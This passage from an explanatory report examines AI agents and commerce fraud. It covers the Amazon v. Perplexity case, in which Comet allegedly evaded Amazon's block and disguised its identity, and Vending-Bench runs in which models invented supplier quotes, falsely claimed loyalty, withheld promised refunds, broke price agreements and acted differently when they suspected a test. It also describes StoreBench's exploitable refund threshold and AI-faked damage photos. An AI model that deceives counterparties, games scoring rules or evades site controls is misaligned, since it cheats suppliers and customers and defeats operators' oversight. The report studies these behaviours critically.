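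A prosecutor could argue that the other member's reservation was behind a login and that Bird had no right to change it. But Bird says he learned of the cancellation only when the agent reported it, which would mean he didn't intend it. If he had then told the agent to remove the next two people, his defence would have been much weaker. The early bookings are harder to classify, because he was entitled to book classes, but not that early.

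According to Jungco, the technology lawyer Hayden Delaney told the ABC that liability in Australia could fall on the user, the developer of the agent software, the developer of the model or even the operator of the vulnerable system, depending on the circumstances. A California statute, AB 316, addresses how far users are responsible for acts they did not request.

The main American law is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which Congress passed in the 1980s to deal with hacking. It now protects any computer used in interstate commerce, which includes every sizeable online shop. It is a criminal statute, but it also lets victims sue. In *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc*, Judge Smith (2026) wrote that a company suing under the Act's main access provision must prove that the defendant intentionally accessed a protected computer, without authorisation or beyond what was authorised,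 and obtained information from it. The company must also have suffered at least $5,000 of loss within a year. One false $48 refund falls far short of that, though a provider may be able to count what it spends on responding towards the $5,000.

### Amazon v. Perplexity

The AI company Perplexity makes a web browser, Comet, with an optional agent called the Assistant that can shop on Amazon through the user's own account. The Assistant takes screenshots of the page on the user's computer and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions on what to do next. Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's directly.

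Amazon told Perplexity's chief executive both before and after Comet's release that it did not permit this. According to PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace*, Amazon alleges in its complaint that it put up a technical barrier on 19 August 2025 and that within 24 hours Perplexity released a version of Comet that evaded it. Amazon formally demanded in October that Perplexity stop, and sued in November under the federal Act and a similar Californian law.

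Perplexity argued that an agent acting for a user inherits that user's permissions. Judge Maxine Chesney sided with Amazon on 9 March 2026 and granted a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that would have kept Comet's agent out of Amazon customers' accounts while the case continued. She found strong evidence that the agent had the users' permission but not Amazon's. She also accepted that Amazon had spent well over $5,000 on its response, including employees' time building tools to detect and block Comet. At the hearing she had called it a close decision. Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026) reported that the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, soon paused the order, so it never took full effect.

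On 4 August 2026, three judges of that court cancelled the injunction without deciding whose permission counts. Smith's opinion instead resolves the earlier question of who "accessed" Amazon's computers. To access a computer means to enter it, and the Act punishes "whoever" does so without authorisation. The Assistant is a tool, not a person, so it cannot be the one who enters. Perplexity had received screenshots and sent instructions, but that alone did not count as entering Amazon's servers. The user was therefore the one who had entered Amazon's computers, with the Assistant's help.

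Amazon's best precedent was a 2016 case that Facebook won against Power Ventures, whose service caused messages to go out on Facebook even after Facebook had told it to stop. Smith replied that the court in that case had assumed that Power Ventures accessed Facebook's computers, and had focused its analysis on whether the company had permission. He also relied on the rule of lenity, under which courts read an ambiguous criminal statute in the defendant's favour. He pointed out that if Perplexity were an intruder, its users could face criminal liability for helping it, and he thought it unlikely that Congress had meant to expose them to prosecution for shopping this way.

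Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI* reported that Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider. The court refused on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). The August ruling therefore stands, and the case returns to Judge Chesney's court. The ruling addresses whether Amazon was likely to win on the evidence so far and is not a final judgment.

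The digital-rights group EFF, which had filed a brief supporting this reading of the Act, called the result legally and technically correct because users, not Perplexity, operate the tool. The weakness of the reasoning is that much depends on where the browser runs. Amazon would see much the same clicks if the Assistant ran on Perplexity's own servers and logged in from there, yet the law firm Cooley warns in *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent 'Access' to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) that this design would be riskier for the developer. However, Congress wrote the Act to address break-ins, where it does matter who gained access.

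If the user is the one who accesses the site, the user is also the obvious person to sue. *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026) includes comments by the law professor Eric Goldman, who raises this point. He compares the case with one from 2007, in which Ticketmaster successfully sued RMG, a company whose software helped ticket brokers grab scarce seats. He asks whether, under the new reasoning, Ticketmaster should have sued only the brokers. Smith left Amazon free to control access through its terms of service with users and did not rule out other claims against Perplexity, such as tort claims.

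For a gym member in California, the same reasoning would make the member, rather than Anthropic or OpenClaw's developers, the person who entered the booking system. It would not make him liable for the cancellation, since the Act requires intentional access and he had not asked for it. The reasoning also has little bearing on an agent that collects a refund its user isn't owed. A customer who logs in to her own account to make a false claim has permission to use it, so the shop has a stronger case over the false claim than over the access.

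### Is a hidden agent a false statement?

Amazon complained in part that the Assistant did not identify itself. When a browser requests a page, it identifies itself with a short text called a user-agent string. Amazon wanted Comet's string to show when the agent was active, so that Amazon could block the agent. Search Engine Journal reports that Amazon's October letter demanded that Perplexity stop disguising Comet as Google's Chrome browser.

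Amazon's argument has some force, because a string that names a browser is closer to an express statement than to silence. The string also influenced what Amazon did, since Amazon would have refused the request had it known the request came from the Assistant. Amazon's case would be even stronger if Perplexity changed the string on purpose after Amazon had blocked the Assistant, but the companies dispute whether it did.

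On the other side, a browser's user-agent string was never a declaration that a human is present. Browsers have long included each other's names in these strings so that websites display properly, and Chrome's mentions Safari. Each order also came from a real customer using her own account. Bloomberg Law's *Ninth Circuit Weighs AI Shopping Fraud Case* (2026) reports that Perplexity called Amazon's theory an "alarming expansion" of a law against breaking and entering.

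The courts have not settled the point. Amazon also sued under the part of the Act that covers access for the purpose of fraud, but Judge Chesney did not address that claim in the order, and Amazon did not argue it on appeal.

Even if hiding the agent is misleading, it is hard to call it fraud when the customer pays Amazon the full price, because American wire fraud requires an intent to cheat as well as to deceive. Amazon said that the Assistant might not choose the best price or delivery method, which could discourage customers, but Smith found the evidence of that harm weak.

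The answer changes when the price depends on the buyer being human. Suppose the lamp shop offers its $60 lamp for $6 to the first ten people who solve a puzzle themselves, and asks each buyer to tick a box confirming that no automated tool helped. A user who has the agent solve the puzzle and tick the box has made a false statement to save $54. If the shop never asks, the user has only kept quiet about the agent, and a prosecutor would have to show that placing the order implied that a human had solved the puzzle.

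## Simulated businesses in which agents lied about prices and refunds

The gym-booking agent achieved its goal without telling the gym anything false. In a simulated vending-machine business, however, AI agents with a profit goal have lied without being asked to. They told suppliers about rival quotes that did not exist, and one promised a customer a refund and then decided not to send it.

### How the vending-machine test works

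Andon Labs, which tests how well AI agents run businesses, built the simulation, called Vending-Bench 2. An agent starts with $500 and runs a vending machine for a simulated year. It looks for suppliers online, bargains with them by email, stocks the machine, sets prices and deals with customers who want refunds. Some suppliers are dishonest and quote absurd prices or deliver something other than what they offered. According to *Vending-Bench 2 Tests AI Long-Term Business Coherence*, the agent pays a $2 daily fee, and a run takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages. The score is the bank balance at the end of the year, and each model's published score is the average of five runs, according to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*.

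In its system card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic quotes instructions telling the agent that it will be "judged solely on your bank account balance" and that it should "do what it takes to maximize profits".

In a second version, the Arena, several agents each run a machine at the same location. Futurism notes that this leads to price wars. The agents can email each other, trade stock and agree on prices.

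### Loyalty claims and invented quotes

Opus 4.6 finished its year with $8,017.59 in February 2026, well above the previous record of $5,478.20 set by Google's Gemini 3 Pro. It earned this partly by misleading its suppliers. Claude World, a website that summarised Andon Labs' findings, reports that the agent told one supplier it was a loyal customer that bought at least 500 units a month exclusively from them. In fact it had been buying from the supplier's competitors, and it placed only one more order with that supplier. The supplier cut its price by 40 per cent. The agent also cited rival quotes for chips of 50 to 80 cents a unit, but no such quotes appeared in the simulation's data.

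Suppose, with invented figures, that a supplier cuts its price from $1 to 60 cents a unit because a customer promises to buy 500 units a month for a year. If the customer orders 500 units and leaves, the supplier has given up $200 for future orders that never come. The supplier can check its own records to see how much the customer buys from it, but it can't see what the customer buys elsewhere. A safer contract would charge $1 at first and credit 40 cents a unit once the customer has bought 3,000 units. A customer who exaggerated and bought less would then pay full price, so the supplier wouldn't have to rely on the promise.

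Rival quotes are harder to deal with. The supplier can ask to see the quote, but an agent can forge a document almost as easily as it can make up a number. The supplier is probably safer basing its price on its costs and letting the customer leave if there really is a better offer.

We don't know how much of the 40 per cent came from the lie. The suppliers in Vending-Bench are language models too, and might be easier to fool than human wholesalers. Some of them start with inflated prices, so honest haggling might have achieved much the same. *E-Commerce Bench* (Fan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) criticises these suppliers as highly random and open to manipulation. In its own simulated marketplace, fixed rules decide every price and concession, and a language model only puts the decision into words.

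An agent that gives a false quote may not be lying. The simulation trims older messages as the year goes on, so an agent could misremember a price it read months earlier. That would matter in a fraud case, which depends partly on what the speaker knew.

Buyers bluff all the time. "I won't pay more than 60 cents" is a bargaining position, but "another distributor quoted me 60 cents" is a factual claim that may lead the supplier to lower its price. If the buyer knows there was no such quote, the claim comes close to the wording of the British Fraud Act 2006, and the argument would mostly be about whether the bluff was dishonest.

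### The $3.50 refund

There is less doubt about what Opus 4.6 knew in its dealings with a simulated customer called Bonnie. It had told her it would refund $3.50 but had not sent the money. In the reasoning that Anthropic reprints, the model considered telling her that the refund had gone through, then rejected the idea because "that's dishonest and she'll keep emailing me". It considered not replying, since she would probably give up. Then it decided to pay, because answering more emails would take time worth more than $3.50. (Each action uses up simulated working time, so this was a fair calculation.) Finally it went back to skipping the refund, reasoning that every dollar matters.

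This passage mentions cost repeatedly but honesty once. Telling Bonnie that the refund had been processed would have been plainly false. Breaking the promise is harder to classify. If the agent meant to pay when it made the promise, Bonnie has an unpaid debt. If it never meant to pay, the promise was false, because the Fraud Act counts statements about one's own intentions as representations. The published reasoning covers only what came after the promise. If a real shop had deployed the agent, there would be a separate question of whose intention counts, which comes up again with California's AB 316.

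The agent saved little money by avoiding refunds. According to Claude World, its end-of-year review listed "Refund Avoidance" as a success that had saved hundreds of dollars. Saving even $200 would mean that about 57 customers did not receive refunds of $3.50 each, but $200 is only 2.5 per cent of the final balance. Cheaper stock probably contributed much more to that balance.

In this case the seller's agent cheated the customer, which is the reverse of most refund fraud. But an agent that complains on a shopper's behalf faces a similar choice between telling the truth and making a false claim to get more money.

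### Later models

Andon Labs found similar deception in two of Anthropic's next models, Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview. The deception then stopped for a while. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026), published on 28 May, reports that Opus 4.8 did not lie to suppliers or falsely promise refunds. It still joined price-fixing agreements, though less often than the earlier models.

Opus 4.8 also ran its business much worse than Opus 4.7. It sent roughly thirty times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers, including more than $9,000 in one run for a "membership". Opus 4.7 negotiated supplier prices down to about half of what Opus 4.8 accepted.

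Honesty may have cost the agent some money by weakening its bargaining, but most of its mistakes had nothing to do with honesty. It often left its machine mostly empty, kept its cola price too high after sales had stopped, and rewrote the same strategy document about 100 times in a run. It did much better when Andon Labs had it write less reasoning, perhaps because it then lost track of earlier events less often. Distill Intelligence's *Andon Labs* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 beat Opus 4.7 in the Arena without deceiving anyone.

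Two weeks later, Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) described a return to lying. Claude Fable 5 falsely told a supplier that it had "a competing distributor quoting lower", and it reasoned that it could skip paying a customer "since customers are part of the simulation anyway". Despite these tactics, it earned less than Opus 4.7 at every level of reasoning effort and finished behind GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 in the Arena.

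Fable 5 did refuse to commit insurance fraud, even when the testers tried to make it. Andon Labs speculates that the model avoids conduct that is easy to detect rather than conduct that does more harm. A simpler explanation is that the model learned from what people write, and people widely condemn insurance fraud as a crime but widely treat bluffing a supplier as part of business.

TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that Claude Opus 5 reached a record average balance of $11,182 while making up supplier bids and ignoring complaints that should have led to refunds. This figure isn't directly comparable with the $8,017.59 that Opus 4.6 earned, because Opus 4.6 ran on its own while Opus 5 competed against GPT-5.6 Sol and Moonshot's Kimi K3. TechFeed, a Japanese technology site, adds that Opus 5, unlike Opus 4.6, did not falsely promise refunds. Ignoring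 a complaint may break a seller's obligations, but it is less clearly a false statement than promising a refund the seller never meant to give.

Opus 5 also broke 11 agreements with its rivals, compared with two for GPT-5.6 Sol and one for Kimi K3. According to Retail Systems' *AI Model Cheats Its Way to Top Score in Vending Machine Simulation* (2026), Opus 5 agreed to fix prices and then secretly lowered its own.

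Less than a week earlier, Anthropic had called Opus 5 its most aligned model to date on its automated behavioural audit, meaning that its behaviour best matched what the company intends. Both findings can be right, because the audit averages over many kinds of situation, and a model can behave well in nearly all of them and still bluff suppliers when its only goal is money. A company that wants an agent to buy stock should care more about the simulation result than about the audit average.

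### Did the instruction cause it?

An agent told to do what it takes might reasonably infer that its employer accepts underhanded tactics. Anthropic calls the wording unusually direct in inviting single-minded optimisation. The company isn't certain how much the wording contributed to the agent's behaviour, but it advises developers to be more careful with such instructions for Opus 4.6 than for earlier models.

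The instruction can't fully explain the lying, because Opus 4.8 had the same profit goal and Andon Labs found no lies from it. The instruction also contains no mention of deception. The agent chose that method itself, much as the gym agent chose to cancel a stranger's place. Ordinary users give shopping agents similar instructions, such as "Get me the lowest price you can", and the Max Planck studies found that people cheat more when they can set a profit goal and leave the method to a machine.

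The obvious experiment would be to run the same model many times with the original wording, with a milder version, and with an added sentence that forbids false statements. If the added sentence stopped the lies without reducing profit much, companies could use it as a safeguard, at least for the agents they run themselves. Anthropic's rewording of the airline policy worked roughly this way. But a buyer who wants its supplier to believe it has a better offer has no reason to add the sentence.

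### Did the agents think it was only a game?

Fable 5's remark about simulated customers suggests that it believed, at least some of the time, that it was in a simulation. If a model believes that nobody will be hurt, a lie to a supplier is more like a bluff in poker, and is weaker evidence of how the model would treat a real wholesaler.

The best objection to this evidence is probably that the agents often knew they were in a simulation. But Opus 4.8 often knew this too, and Andon Labs still found no lies to suppliers. Fable 5 also didn't treat the simulation as a complete excuse. In one run it ruled out price-fixing as "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation", but later considered it again under the name "market stabilization". According to TechFeed, Lukas Petersson of Andon Labs argues that people can tell a video game from real life, but that nobody has established that AI models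 can reliably do the same.

Anthropic reprints the UK AI Security Institute's figures from other tests. Shown one test conversation and one real one, Opus 4.6 picked out the test 80 per cent of the time. Shown a single test conversation, it recognised it as a test only 45.5 per cent of the time. For a shop, the worry is that an agent will mistake a real supplier for a simulated one and be more willing to lie, but these figures don't measure how often that happens.

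Models can also behave better when they suspect a test. Opus 4.8 sometimes turned down a deal because it thought the simulation might punish it. Andon Labs contrasts this with the older Claude Sonnet 4.5, which wrote that ethics and integrity mattered more than short-term gains. A model that is honest for fear of punishment might be less honest with a supplier it knows cannot check.

### How much can five runs show?

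Five runs are enough to show that an agent can lie without being told to, but too few to show how often it does. If a model tells no lies in five runs, the true share of runs with a lie could still be as high as 45 per cent, at the 95 per cent confidence level.

Andon Labs acknowledges the problem for Fable 5's price-fixing in the Arena. In separate business simulations, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. If both models were equally inclined to form cartels, chance would still produce a gap at least this large about one time in ten.

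The most vivid examples also come from thousands of messages that Andon Labs searched for misconduct, so they don't show how often agents lie. It would be more useful to know the share of all negotiations in which an agent makes a false claim, and how much the claim changes the price. With those figures, researchers could compare models properly and estimate how much a supplier with a thousand AI customers might lose.

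### A market with a penalty for lying

Bonnie could send another email, but the published accounts don't suggest that she could reverse her card payment or go to court. Agents might lie less if they were punished for it. But small lies often go unpunished in real markets too. Few people would sue over $3.50, and a supplier that loses a few cents a unit because of an invented quote may never find out.

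*Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (Lei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) directly tested the effect of a penalty. Ten sellers and ten buyers, all running on the older model GPT-4o, traded for ten rounds. Each seller decided whether to make good or poor items and how to describe them. Buyers learned an item's quality only after paying, and then rated the seller. In one of the two setups compared, sellers could also attach a warrant, a promise backed by a deposit. A buyer who received a poor item under a warrant for a good one could pay $1 to challenge the warrant and collect the seller's $8 deposit.

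| Sale | Seller's profit | Buyer's gain |
|---|---|---|
| Good item, described honestly | $4 | $4 |
| Poor item, described honestly | $1 | $1 |
| Poor item, described as good | $6 | −$4 |
| The same, with a warrant that the buyer successfully challenges | −$2 | $3 |

If buyers challenge a share p of false warrants, a seller earns an average of $6 − $8p from each one. An honest sale of a good item earns $4, so lying is less profitable than honesty once buyers challenge more than a quarter of false warrants.

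With ratings alone, sellers misdescribed an average of 46 items out of 357 sold, or about 13 per cent. With warrants available, they misdescribed 14 out of 462, or 3 per cent. Both sides also earned more, because the sellers made more good items. But when Lei and colleagues gave the sellers a message about a price war, deception was almost as common with warrants as without.

A profit goal evidently does not make every model as dishonest as the market allows, as the 13 per cent figure illustrates. Every item sold, whatever the seller's ratings, so a seller that cared only about profit would have lied about every item in every round. The instructions named profit as the sole objective and let sellers advertise any quality they liked, yet GPT-4o described most of its goods honestly.

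Lei and colleagues also asked the sellers about their plans, and the answers look much worse. All of them said they would switch to poor goods in a final round, when ratings no longer mattered. On average, 63 per cent would take a new identity to escape bad reviews, and 43 per cent would sell poor goods at the start, before buyers had any ratings to read. Nobody had instructed the sellers to exploit these weaknesses, but the questions came close to suggesting it, since each offered two options and one of them spelled out the exploit. In the question about new identities, the sellers were told that they had many bad reviews because of their own past fraud, whether or not that was true. These interviews are therefore weaker evidence than how the sellers actually handled their goods.

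A shop could apply the deposit idea to refunds. It could pay a $48 claim at once but ask for a random share of items back, and charge customers whose items are undamaged. If checks are rare, the charge has to be large. If the shop inspects one item in ten, a false claim succeeds nine times in ten, so the charge would have to exceed $432 to make lying unprofitable. With a charge of $48, the shop would have to inspect more than half of the items.

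### Why 80 cents on the dollar was the best refund

Raghuvanshi, Vedere and Wang (2026), in *StoreBench*, give an example in which an agent could underpay customers without lying to anyone. StoreBench is a simulated online clothing shop that an agent runs for between 30 and 365 days. The score runs from 0 to 1. Growth in the shop's assets counts for 0.7 of it, and handling returns well counts for 0.1. (The rest covers on-time delivery and attendance.)

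An early version counted a return as fully handled if the customer got back at least 80 per cent of the price. Suppose the shop's only returns are 100 jackets that customers bought for $50 each.

| Share refunded | Shop pays | Score for returns, early version | Score for returns, repaired version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | $5,000 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 90% | $4,500 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| 80% | $4,000 | 0.10 | 0.08 |

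In the early version, the shop keeps $1,000 by refunding 80 per cent, and its score for returns does not fall. If it refunds less, the customer rejects the money and the shop eventually pays a fine, so the best refund for the shop is exactly 80 per cent. This is the same kind of policy gap as the airline upgrade, since the shop openly offers $40 and the customer takes it.

Raghuvanshi and colleagues repaired the rule by making the score proportional to the share refunded. By their published formula, this works only if refunds are small compared with the asset growth needed for full marks. The $1,000 that the shop keeps now lowers its score for returns by 0.02 but still raises its score for assets. If full marks for assets require $50,000 of growth, the $1,000 adds 0.7 × 1,000/50,000 = 0.014, so refunding in full scores higher. If they require only $20,000, it adds 0.035, and underpaying again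 scores higher. The two effects balance at $35,000, seven times the total refunds due.

Two other faults in the early version made honest agents look bad. The software counted customers who were refunded in instalments as unpaid, because it checked only single refunds. Some full refunds also failed because the software rounded them up by a fraction of a cent, while smaller refunds went through. Checking that the system lets an agent refund customers properly is therefore useful before concluding from low refunds that the agent is cheating them.

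With the faults repaired, current models still refunded too little. Customers rejected the partial refunds, the deadlines passed, and the shop paid fines that left it worse off than full refunds would have. The models kept underpaying refunds despite the fines. They may have been trying to save money and misjudged the rules, or they may have been careless. Human experts who ran the same shop handled 93 per cent of returns and scored higher than any model on the combined measure of deliveries and returns.

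Real refund rules have thresholds too. On the Chinese platform that approved refunds of up to 20 yuan more or less directly, a claim just below the limit got less scrutiny than one just above it. An agent that files many claims could find such a limit by trial and error, without being told to look for it. The platform can make knowing the limit less useful by checking a random sample of the claims below it.

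## Faked damage claims and what false refunds cost retailers

The agents in these simulations cheated without anyone asking them to. In the best-documented use of AI for refund fraud in real shops, a customer decides to lie and uses an image generator to fake the evidence.

### Six dead crabs

In November 2025, a customer bought eight live crabs from Gao Jing, who sells seafood online from Jiangsu province in eastern China. The next day the customer sent photos and videos and claimed that six had arrived dead (Li, 2025, *Police punish shopper after AI video used in fake crab claim*). Gao refunded 195 yuan, about $27.

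Gao then noticed that the dead crabs' legs were oddly stiff and upright. Gülen (2025), in *Retailers struggle to spot AI-doctored images in refund requests*, adds that the crabs had the wrong number of legs. One video showed two males and four females, while another showed three of each. Gao had shipped four males and four females, so either count was possible, but the two videos couldn't show the same six crabs.

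After Gao posted about the claim online, she faced a privacy complaint and threats from strangers. She reported the buyer to the police in Guangzhou, who found that the buyer had made a fake video on a mobile phone. They detained the buyer for eight days, and Gao got her money back.

A family citrus shop had less success, according to China Daily (2025). Its owner filmed every parcel before sending it, but buyers still claimed refunds with photos of rotten or infested fruit. The platform rejected the shop's complaint, saying it couldn't tell whether the images were AI-generated. The orders came to less than 1,000 yuan ($142), too little for a criminal fraud case. The crab refund was even smaller, but Chinese police can impose fines or short detention for fraud below the criminal threshold.

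Proving that a claim is false can also cost far more than paying it. City News Service's *Seller Drives 1,600km Over US$28 Dispute, Sparking 'Refund-Only' Abuse Debate* describes a man who sold a durian to a buyer who said it was mouldy. The seller twice made a 1,600-kilometre round trip to the buyer's city and searched the bins near the buyer's home for the packaging. The police eventually decided that the buyer had fabricated pictures to support the claim. By then the seller had spent more than 5,000 yuan, about 25 times the refund.

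### An $800,000 ring

Forter, which sells fraud prevention to retailers, says it stopped a much larger fraud ring. According to Home of Direct Commerce's *80 per cent of retail fraud uses AI and returns abuse rising* (2026), the ring bought cheap items from home and fashion retailers, used AI to make them look broken in photographs, and collected instant refunds while keeping the goods. Forter put the fraud at $800,000 but named no retailers, and it is unclear whether the ring collected the whole sum or only tried to.

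If the average refund was $40, the ring would have needed 20,000 claims. People can file many claims without an AI agent. Lu's *China teen makes fraudulent returns on cosmetics platform, profiting US$570,000 from resale* describes a 17-year-old in Shanghai who made 11,900 false refund applications, worth about $48 each, by exploiting a loophole in a shop's refund policy. A court sentenced him to six years in prison.

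Fraud rings help ordinary shoppers obtain false refunds in exchange for a percentage of the money, according to a Forter finding reported in Retail Gazette's *Retailers face surge in AI-generated fake damage claims and refund scams*. This helps the rings because each claim can come from a real customer with a real address and perhaps years of honest orders.

Organised groups probably don't account for most false refunds, though. Happy Returns, which handles returns for online shops, attributes nearly one in five fraudulent orders in its 2026 data to organised networks, according to the National Retail Federation (2026), the American retailers' trade body. The rest may include many people like the crab buyer.

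### Why shops pay before they see the goods

The main reason is that most customers who report damage are telling the truth and want their money quickly. Boll & Branch, an American seller of expensive bed linen, usually sends a replacement as soon as a customer provides a photo of the defect. Its chief executive, Scott Tannen, says in Modern Retail's *From Boll & Branch to Bogg, brands are battling a surge* (2026) that the company has to start by assuming that customers only want what they paid for.

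Returns are also expensive. Appriss Retail's *The 2026 Total Retail Loss Benchmark Report* (2026) estimates that processing a return costs the retailer 30 per cent of the item's value, or $12 for a $40 item. If the item really is broken, or is perishable food such as crabs or fruit, the retailer spends that money to get back something it can't sell.

On a marketplace, the platform may decide the claim while the seller bears the loss, which gives the platform less reason to check buyers' photos than to keep buyers happy. *AI“图”谋不轨乱象频发，电商售后如何堵住漏洞？* (肖, 2026), a report for the Chinese newspaper Workers' Daily, describes a clothing seller who spotted signs of editing in a buyer's photo. When she pointed them out, the buyer dropped the claim, but applied again the next day and asked the platform to step in. The seller refused to pay, and the platform refunded the buyer anyway. She said that refusing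 refunds also risks bad reviews, which make her shop less visible to other customers.

NDTV reports that in April Chinese platforms dropped the "refund only" option, which let buyers get their money back and keep the goods. But the clothing seller's story appeared in August 2026, so some form of the option evidently survives.

### What a photograph used to prove

A photograph is useful evidence only if an honest customer can produce it more easily than a dishonest one. Suppose nine of every 100 people who claim damage are lying. All 91 honest customers can photograph the damage, but only two of the liars can fake a convincing picture. If the shop pays only claims with a photograph, it pays 93 claims, of which about 2 per cent are false. Once all nine liars can fake a convincing picture with an image generator, the shop pays all 100 claims, of which 9 per cent are false, just as it would if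 it didn't require a photograph.

Customers could already make false damage claims by breaking the item, copying a picture of damage from a review or using Photoshop. But breaking the item leaves them with a damaged item, a copied picture may show the wrong product, and Photoshop takes some skill. With AI, they can photograph the actual item, add a crack to the photo, and keep or resell the item intact. A court in Hengshan county, Hunan province, recently convicted a man of fraud for doing this with fruit. According to 肖, he faked pictures of rot and mould on durians and other expensive fruit, claimed more than 100 refunds worth over 16,000 yuan, and sold the good fruit to other people.

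Many of the fakes sellers describe were easy to spot. A tear in Boll & Branch's sheets didn't look like torn cotton, and one image carried an AI watermark. A customer of Bogg, which makes plastic tote bags, sent the same photograph twice, the second time with a rip added. In another picture, a bottle of make-up had supposedly leaked all over a parcel, but the boxes around it were dry.

But sellers can only describe the fakes they noticed, and Tannen acknowledged that some had probably got through. Forter says the images are now so good that people can't reliably spot them. It sells an alternative to human inspection, so it has an interest in saying this, but it is probably right. Bogg was seeing only a couple of suspected fakes a month in early 2026, so the problem was still small for at least some shops.

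### Which steps does AI carry out?

The crab and Hengshan cases show that people use AI to make the pictures, but not that an AI agent has chosen a shop, ordered an item, invented damage and argued for a refund. The evidence for the steps between these two varies.

| Step | Evidence that software carries it out |
|---|---|
| Making the photo or video | Strong: the police findings in the crab case and the Hengshan conviction |
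| Forging delivery receipts and police reports | Executives at two companies that sell returns or fraud-prevention services told Modern Retail about it |
| Writing angry, persuasive complaints | An executive at Signifyd, another fraud-prevention company, told Modern Retail about it |
| Filing many claims from changing internet addresses | Gülen reports it of organised crime groups, without a named case |
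| Approving small refunds | Strong: platform workers described the rules to Zhang and colleagues |
| Running the whole fraud from order to refund | Presumed: none of these cases documents it |

Some of the confusion comes from how people use the word "agent". Forter's chief executive, Michael Reitblat, spoke of shoppers using "an AI agent to doctor a photo", but a program that edits a picture on request doesn't necessarily file the claim.

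Someone has probably tried the rest. Agents such as OpenClaw can already operate websites and email, so they should be able to submit a refund form. A retailer would struggle to notice, because an agent's claim arrives through the same account and form as a person's.

### What a false claim is worth to the claimant

The average gain from one false claim is

pV − c − qS

where p is the chance that the provider approves the claim, V is the value of the refund, c is the cost of making the attempt, q is the chance of a sanction, and S is how bad the sanction would be, in money. A person who cares only about money will make the claim if the result is above zero.

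The crab buyer's refund was worth $27. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the claim had a 60 per cent chance of success, making the video took a dollar's worth of effort, and the buyer would have paid $800 to avoid eight days in detention. Without any risk of punishment, the claim would have been worth 0.6 × $27 − $1 = $15.20 on average. The threat of detention would have deterred the buyer only if the chance of it was above $15.20/$800, or about one in 50. Given how much trouble Gao had to go to, the real chance was probably lower.

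Automation lowers c, the cost of each attempt, and this matters most to people who sell refund fraud as a service. If a ring keeps 20 per cent of each $40 refund and succeeds 60 per cent of the time, it earns $4.80 per attempt. That is less than the $10 of a person's time assumed in the lamp example, but far more than the agent's 20 cents. Cheap items, which used to bring in too little to justify the effort, become the best targets because shops check them least.

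Automation may also raise p, since an agent can keep changing its story after a refusal. Shops can't easily counter this by refusing more claims. If a shop catches 70 per cent of false $40 claims, the fraudster still makes an average of $12 per attempt, less 20 cents for the agent. Because a refusal carries no penalty, the fraud stays profitable until the expected penalty, qS, exceeds $11.80. A lawyer quoted by 肖 makes a similar point about platforms that only close the offender's account, since the offender can open another.

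The effect on qS is less obvious. If each claim has an independent 1 per cent chance of exposing the person behind it, someone who makes 100 claims has a 63 per cent chance of exposure. The sanction also grows with the total. The crab buyer got eight days for one refund, the Hengshan man got a criminal conviction for more than 100, and the Shanghai teenager got six years for 11,900. Large-scale fraud should therefore be riskier than an occasional lie, as long as somebody connects the claims. Fraudsters can prevent that by changing internet addresses and borrowing other customers' accounts.

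### How much do retailers lose?

The two best-known estimates cover the United States and differ considerably. The National Retail Federation's *2025 Retail Returns Landscape* (2025), published that October with Happy Returns, projected $849.9 billion of returns for the year and found that 9 per cent of returns were fraudulent. Appriss Retail, which sells software for deciding whether to accept returns, estimated the year's returns at $706 billion and the share lost to fraud and abuse at 14.2 per cent. Appriss Retail (2024) estimated the previous year's share at 15.14 per cent.

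| Estimate | Total returns | Share | Amount | What the share covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National Retail Federation, 2025 | $849.9 billion | 9% | About $76 billion | Returns that retailers consider fraudulent, leaving out wardrobing and bracketing |
| Appriss Retail, 2025 | $706 billion | 14.2% | $100 billion | Fraud (2%) and "excessive but legitimate returns" (12%) |
| Appriss Retail, 2024 | $685 billion | 15.14% | $103 billion | Returns by customers who knew that the item didn't qualify for a refund |

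Wardrobing means wearing something and then returning it, and bracketing means ordering several sizes or colours, intending to send most of them back. The federation regards bracketing as normal shopping, but Appriss counts both practices as abuse, along with returning a high proportion of purchases. Appriss says most of the customers involved don't realise they are doing anything wrong.

Most of Appriss's $100 billion therefore isn't fraud in any legal sense. Its figure for fraud alone is $14 billion, less than a fifth of what the federation's figures imply. The apparent improvement from 15.14 to 14.2 per cent means little, because the earlier definition counted only customers who knew the item didn't qualify, while the later one includes those who didn't know.

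The $76 billion in the table is a rough estimate, calculated as 9 per cent of $849.9 billion. The federation and Happy Returns asked 358 people who work in e-commerce at large American retailers what percentage of their returns were fraudulent. The average includes only retailers that track such fraud. Respondents gave a share of the number of returns rather than of their dollar value, so the calculation assumes that fraudulent returns are worth as much as honest ones. The survey also left out small shops, whose fraud rates may differ.

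The two estimates of total returns in 2025 differ by $144 billion, more than either organisation's estimate of the fraud. The federation's respondents made their forecasts in August and September, before the Christmas season, whereas Appriss combined its clients' transactions with a consumer survey and outside figures.

Everyone who publishes these numbers has something to gain from large ones. Happy Returns advertises that it checks items when customers drop them off, Appriss sells a system for warning and refusing customers, and the federation lobbies for retailers. This may explain why "$100 billion" gets into headlines more often than "$14 billion", though it doesn't make the figures wrong. The numbers also change as people repeat them. Modern Retail credits the federation and Happy Returns with a fraud rate of about 14 per cent, but the figure in their own report is 9 per cent.

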